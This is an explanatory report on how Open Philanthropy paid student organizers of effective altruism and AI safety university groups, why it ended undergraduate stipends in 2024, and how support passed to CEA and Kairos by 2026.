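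This is a better argument for the Century Fellowship than for a grant covering ten hours a week. Bergal gave two other reasons for paying part-time students, which she thought applied even to people who would have organized for free. She believed that pay generally led people to do better work, and that it showed others that organizing didn't require large sacrifices. A student with experience of campaigning groups also supported paying organizers, writing that good ones often left for the first part-time job they could get, even one they were far overqualified for.

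Zabel also considered a case in which raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. She assumed that an average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Leaving the other risks aside, she was "pretty confident" that the raise would then be worth it.

She did not say how many hours she had in mind. At 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500 per organizer. Giving it to 20 groups with one paid organizer each would cost $90,000 for the year and make one more of them very strong.

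Open Philanthropy did not publish the estimates it would have used to judge that price, because they were rough and contained sensitive opinions about the value of particular kinds of work. But in its 2020 survey, the team had used a $150,000 donation as a rough test of what one person was worth to the field. By that test, $90,000 is a good price if the stronger group produces even one more person who passes. CEA counted eight to ten people a year at the top campuses. Even if only a few of them would pass, the example's figures could be well off and $90,000 would still be a good price.

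It has less room if the gain is smaller or the group has more organizers to pay. The table shows the cost of one additional very strong group for a year, again assuming 300 hours per organizer.

| Gain in the chance of a very strong group | One paid organizer | Three paid organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | $90,000 | $270,000 |
| 2 percentage points | $225,000 | $675,000 |
| 1 percentage point | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |

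In the worst of these cases, the stronger group would have to produce nine more people a year who pass the test, about as many as CEA thought the best campuses produced in total.

The example's conclusion depends almost entirely on the gain of five percentage points, which Zabel assumed. Her evidence was that the number of promising people who credited their group varied widely, even among top universities. She inferred from this that moderate differences between organizers could matter a lot. But groups also differ in age, student body and luck. Even if the organizer matters most, higher pay helps only if it attracts better organizers or gets better work out of the same ones. The example also compares two rates of pay, so it does not address whether a paid organizer does better than a volunteer. Zabel said the team was not sure it would achieve the gain and called the higher pay an experiment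 worth trying for a few years. She and Bergal did not say how they would measure the result.

### The risks they foresaw

Zabel's first worry was that money would attract people who did not share the team's goals. She did not mind this in principle, since Open Philanthropy was "funding work, not feelings", but a student group's achievements are hard to measure and the team had little time to check them. Someone who cared about the goals was less likely to leave for a better offer or quietly use the group for another purpose. But she had also heard many stories of promising people put off by low pay, some of whom had gone on to work the team thought less valuable. She hoped a larger staff would let the team spot most applicants who were only pretending to care.

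That hope depended heavily on the application. If results are hard to measure, a funder has few chances to correct a mistake after making the grant, and an applicant who wants the money knows what to say. The small sums probably protected better against insincere applicants than the application did. Few people would fake an interest in existential risk for ten hours of paid work a week at somewhat more than the usual campus wage, though a full-time grant might tempt more.

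Zabel also expected that paying students might look frivolous. Her policy was to explain unusual decisions openly instead of avoiding them for fear of disapproval, and she thought this had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to the team's goals. On campus, however, organizers usually had to explain the stipends themselves, often to students who had never heard of Open Philanthropy. Zabel thought good pay would seem more natural in an AI safety group, because people associate the subject with the well-paid technology industry and such a group does not claim to have found the best use of money. In 2024, Rose explained that Open Philanthropy had stopped paying undergraduates partly because of how stipends looked on campus.

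Bergal had the least to say about the danger of giving organizers too little support. Her team was new to this work and had fewer people on it than CEA had, so she expected some serious early mistakes and feared that slow decisions would hold up important projects. She admitted she had no great response beyond confidence in her colleagues and the hope that other organizations would provide what Open Philanthropy did not. CEA had found its weekly management calls less useful than expected, so organizers may not have lost much by going without them. Losing the retreats and in-person help may have mattered more, since Bergal's list of unfilled jobs included events for organizers and guidance for new ones.

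Bergal added that the team might be choosing the wrong people. If it was too strict, it was turning away organizers who would have done some good and little harm, perhaps because students who met a weak organizer were no less likely to get involved later. If it was too lenient, it was making the movement less appealing to the most promising students and damaging the trust that helped its members work together. Either mistake would be hard to notice, because a group that never started leaves no record and a student who quits after one bad meeting is unlikely to tell a funder why.

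## How the arrangement ended: student pay and the handover of 2024–2025

By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million in grants to members of the fellowship. It lists about 110 places, not counting duplicates, where it had supported groups, including a few cities such as Munich and Albuquerque. CEA's focus universities had nearly all been American or British, but the fellowship also reached Hanoi University of Science and Technology, the University of Nigeria and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. Princeton, Caltech and the University of Hong Kong had no funded organizers in late 2021. Of the three, only Princeton is on the list, though the list may be incomplete.

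The grants averaged a little over $50,000 per place over about two years. The entire fellowship cost about $3 million a year, which was a small part of its team's spending and as much as CEA had once been willing to spend on a single campus.

Student pay fell after the launch. By December 2024, Open Philanthropy typically paid part-time undergraduates $21–27 an hour in the United States and £15–19 in the United Kingdom. Graduate students and other part-timers typically got $25–32 in the United States and £18–23 in the United Kingdom. The top American rates were about 30% lower than in 2022. An American undergraduate working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks could earn at most $12,150, compared with about $17,300 at the top rate at launch. Full-time organizers in the United States started at $5,500–7,000 a month, with up to 25% more for work requiring technical expertise, such as in AI.

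### The December 2024 announcement

On December 10, 2024, Rose announced two changes that would take effect at the end of the year. EA groups would have to apply to CEA for funding, and undergraduates would no longer get stipends for running groups of any kind. Those who applied by December 31 could still receive a stipend, usually until the end of the academic year. Open Philanthropy would keep paying the expenses of AI safety groups and funding non-students who worked full-time on groups outside effective altruism.

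Rose added that the "vast majority" of the fellowship's other funding went to AI safety groups. The forecasting and rationality groups that Bergal had hoped to support in 2022 therefore received very little.

Rose's main reason for the handover was the effort it took to fund student groups well. By then the team funded more areas than in 2022 and wanted to move its small-grants programs elsewhere when possible. Good Ventures also wanted Open Philanthropy to concentrate on fewer strategies, but Rose said this influence was indirect and that Good Ventures was not leaving the area. CEA already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew them better than a team that only read their applications. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one.

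In 2022, Zabel wanted more open programs because staff time was scarcer than money, but the fellowship seems to have been a poor way to save time. Each grant was small, yet someone still had to judge whether the applicant understood the subject and would deal well with other students.

CEA had given a similar reason for leaving the focus universities in 2022, and its university groups team was still small around the time of the handover, with fewer than three full-time-equivalent staff. It was also pausing its winter retreat and summer internship to make time for mentoring and expanding the team, although Rose had cited retreats as one of the points of contact in CEA's favor.

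CEA took on only part of what Open Philanthropy gave up. It agreed to cover more groups' expenses and had already taken over the pay of the only two full-time organizers of EA university groups that summer, but it did not offer pay for part-time organizers. It thought such pay could be valuable, especially alongside other support, but it lacked the capacity to run a stipend system and saw the drawbacks Rose had described. It promised to look into the question and hoped to publish more by the following summer.

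On January 21, 2025, Rose corrected the announcement, which had originally ended stipends for all students. Rose called this an oversight. Graduate students who ran groups outside effective altruism could still receive stipends, because paying graduate students is less unusual and they give up more, on average, to organize a group. The correction did not apply to graduate students who ran EA groups part-time, since those groups now had to apply to CEA.

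Rose wrote that neither change meant Open Philanthropy thought less of student groups. Its earlier data and some newer evaluations suggested that the groups often helped graduates get jobs where they could do a lot of good. CEA had given a similar assurance when it withdrew in 2022.

### Why undergraduates lost their stipends

Rose called the decision on stipends difficult. In Open Philanthropy's surveys, funded organizers reported that pay had made them more motivated and effective and led them to work more hours. Some could not have organized at all without it. Rose described the average effect as substantive but not enormous.

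The same organizers said that students on their campuses often had a mildly or moderately negative view of stipends, or that they themselves avoided the subject because they worried about how it would look. Rose also noted that groups in other fields rarely paid undergraduates for part-time organizing.

Rose was thinking of "weirdness points", the idea that people will accept only so much strangeness from someone trying to persuade them. Organizers already had to explain unfamiliar ideas about effective altruism or AI, and Rose preferred that they not have to defend their pay as well. Rose cited a 2022 post by George Rosenfeld, who had since joined Open Philanthropy. Rosenfeld had found that defending the movement's spending took up a large part of his first conversations with people about it. Rose acknowledged that the movement spent much more freely in 2022 but thought the problem persisted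 to some extent. Food, retreats and sometimes office space were also unusual at some universities, but Rose judged them better value and kept funding them.

Zabel had called the higher pay an experiment, and these surveys are the nearest thing to a published result. They do not show whether better pay produced stronger groups, which was her question. Organizers could report on their own hours and motivation, but they had a reason to speak well of the money. They were also poorly placed to judge the harm, because students who disliked the stipends might have stayed away. Rose gave no figures for either effect, so readers could not compare the two.

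### The argument over appearances

Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, made the most detailed case against the decision in the comments on Rose's announcement. He argued that if stipends were a good use of money, dropping them to look frugal was wasteful, because Open Philanthropy would have to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good.

Habryka also thought organizers would now have more to explain. Before, they could answer questions about pay by saying that it was cost-effective. Now an honest organizer would have to say that pay made sense by the club's own principles, but that the funder had ended it because people found it odd. The funder hoped to avoid alienating the same students the club wanted to teach about cost-effectiveness. He expected that compromising on principles to protect a reputation would damage the reputation more in the end.

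Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. In his view, Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed the change did less good overall, and it evidently believed the opposite after counting the indirect effects. Habryka answered that such reasoning could justify almost anything, including misdescribing the movement's principles to newcomers if that led them to act better. He thought appearances should carry some weight, but that many people gave them far too much.

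A commenter called David T questioned whether the stipends were cost-effective. Paid organizers might do more than volunteers, but not enough to justify the cost. Suppose a student would organize for 200 hours a year unpaid and 300 hours at $24 an hour. The stipend costs $7,200 and buys 100 extra hours, or $72 for each. That is three times the advertised rate, though it could still be a bargain if the group changes even one career. David T added that an organizer's main job is to interest others in altruism, and that paying organizers well for work that volunteers do in most student societies weakens the appeal.

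Habryka responded that Open Philanthropy staff had told him that funding for university groups was far better than most of their other grants. That supports funding the groups, but it does not show that the stipends were what made them so valuable. David T was also more convincing about what to count. A student group exists largely to make a good impression on people who know little about its subject, so a funder has to consider that impression when judging the value of paying its organizer. Habryka's point about honesty is harder to dismiss, because an organizer still has to give the real reason for the change if a student asks.

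Another commenter, JWS, linked the exchange to a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, which seemed to have stopped funding Lightcone. That conflict may partly explain why the exchange was heated, though it has no bearing on who was right.

### Students who need the money

A commenter called Jason wanted Open Philanthropy to keep stipends for students in financial need and to cap them at the usual wage for student jobs at each university. A student might qualify by receiving need-based financial aid or by giving up a paid job to organize. Jason thought that organizing helps people get jobs in the movement, where competition is strong, and worried that the movement would miss some of its best candidates if only students with family money could afford to organize unpaid.

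Weronika, the only organizer of a university group, told CEA that an Open Philanthropy grant had been the most important factor in setting the group up. Weronika was not in financial difficulty, but expected to need a job eventually and did not think it possible to hold one while studying and running the group. One reader guessed that few applicants were in real hardship. Another thought hardship was the wrong test, and cited reports that 56% of full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom had paid jobs and worked an average of 14.5 hours a week, and that 43% of full-time students in the United States worked.

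Those figures support Jason's proposal, provided that giving up an ordinary job is enough to qualify. Most of the fellowship's grants were for 15 hours a week or less, and the average British student with a job works about 15 hours a week. For many organizers, the realistic alternative to a stipend was therefore a part-time job in a shop or a library. Capping stipends at the local student wage would also have met much of the objection from David T, who had wondered whether Open Philanthropy had considered lower or need-based stipends. Joris Pijpers, who led CEA's university groups team, agreed that some organizers probably depended on the money and said CEA would try to find out how many.

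### The transfer to Kairos

For the first half of 2025, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller program for groups on AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting. Groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses, down from a usual range that had once reached $40,000. Graduate students could still get $25–32 an hour.

On July 22, 2025, Open Philanthropy closed this program too and passed most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to help people start careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy said there had previously been no obvious candidate for the work. It also thought that organizers had benefited from more active support than it had been able to give. It came close to admitting that money and mentoring worked better together, after choosing in 2022 to provide money and leave mentoring to others.

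*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) described the program that would replace Open Philanthropy's. The new program combined the funding with mentoring for AI safety organizers, which CEA had started and Kairos had taken over after CEA's groups team spun it off. CEA had also started an earlier version of the funding.

Each group in the Pathfinder Fellowship first gets $500. Its organizers then draw up a budget with help from a mentor, an experienced organizer who talks to them regularly, and receive longer-term funding based on it. Selected graduate students may also get a stipend. Experienced organizers who do not need a mentor can apply just for funding. Kairos expected to fund groups at about the same level as Open Philanthropy had, and to set a similar standard for accepting them.

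The way groups received the money changed more. Open Philanthropy had usually paid grants to individuals as lump sums. Under Pathfinder, organizers of groups with no legal entity get a payment card with a spending limit through BERI, a nonprofit that handles the money for them. Kairos hoped this would be quicker, simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track. It also leaves less room for the misuse of grants that Zabel had worried about in 2022, since nobody has to hold the group's money in a personal account.

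Some groups had no obvious place in the new arrangement. Pathfinder accepts only AI safety and AI policy groups, and CEA's grants exclude single-cause groups. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* directs EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, and invites organizations with full-time staff to use a general form. A student hoping to start a forecasting or biosecurity club fits none of these categories, although Open Philanthropy had invited such clubs to apply until that July.

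### The position in late 2026

| | EA university groups | AI safety university groups |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of support | CEA | Kairos |
| Pay for undergraduates | No | No |
| Pay for part-time graduate students | No | For some |
| Group expenses | By default $400–9,000 a year, depending on size | $500 at first, then according to a budget |
| Mentoring | Yes, through a separate program | Yes, as part of the fellowship |

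CEA's handover began awkwardly. In May 2025, Jemima (2025) warned in *Important announcement for groups* that CEA would be unable to pay any grants in June or July because it was becoming independent of Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it. Payments resumed on August 11. CEA's *Apply now* (2025) encouraged all EA groups to apply and said that too few had done so in the past.

CEA's *Group Support Grants* sets detailed spending limits, such as $5 per person for event snacks, and excludes stipends and coworking space. At least one organizer must pass an interview about effective altruism and running groups, which about three quarters of active lead organizers pass. CEA's mentoring program did not pay organizers in its fall 2026 round either, though CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* asks anyone who finds this an obstacle to get in touch.

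CEA had meanwhile returned to the top universities with mentoring and retreats. In July 2024, it began giving extra support to groups at ten of them, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that these pilot groups had 84 highly engaged members in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, and that 235 students completed an introductory course, up from 113. Groups in CEA's broader program also grew, from about 200 highly engaged members to about 275, but CEA was supporting more groups.

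The pilot groups therefore grew quickly in the year that stipends for part-time organizers ended. This is some evidence that good groups can do without stipends, but it is not conclusive, because stipends awarded before the deadline generally ran until the summer of 2025. CEA also revived several of the groups during the year, so part of the growth was a recovery from a low point.

For city and national groups, CEA did the opposite of Kairos and separated money from mentoring. In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, Naomi N (2026) announced that the program's grants would continue under EA Funds, now part of CEA, while its check-ins and retreats would end or pass to others. CEA had concluded that most of the program's value came from the grants. But the recipients were 11 established professional groups, whose leaders probably needed less guidance than a student starting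 a club. Even so, some had asked for more support, and CEA expected that without it, groups might find it harder to recruit and keep good organizers.

Kairos was growing much faster. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it $50 million for two years of work, only part of which involved student groups. In *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. It also identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. That total includes people from SPAR, its much larger research program, so it does not show how many came through student groups.

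Kairos was still offering mentoring and money together in its fall 2026 round, which began on August 7. It was also hiring a team for student groups and planned to fund regional organizers who would each serve several groups. Bergal and others at Coefficient Giving had helped shape these plans.
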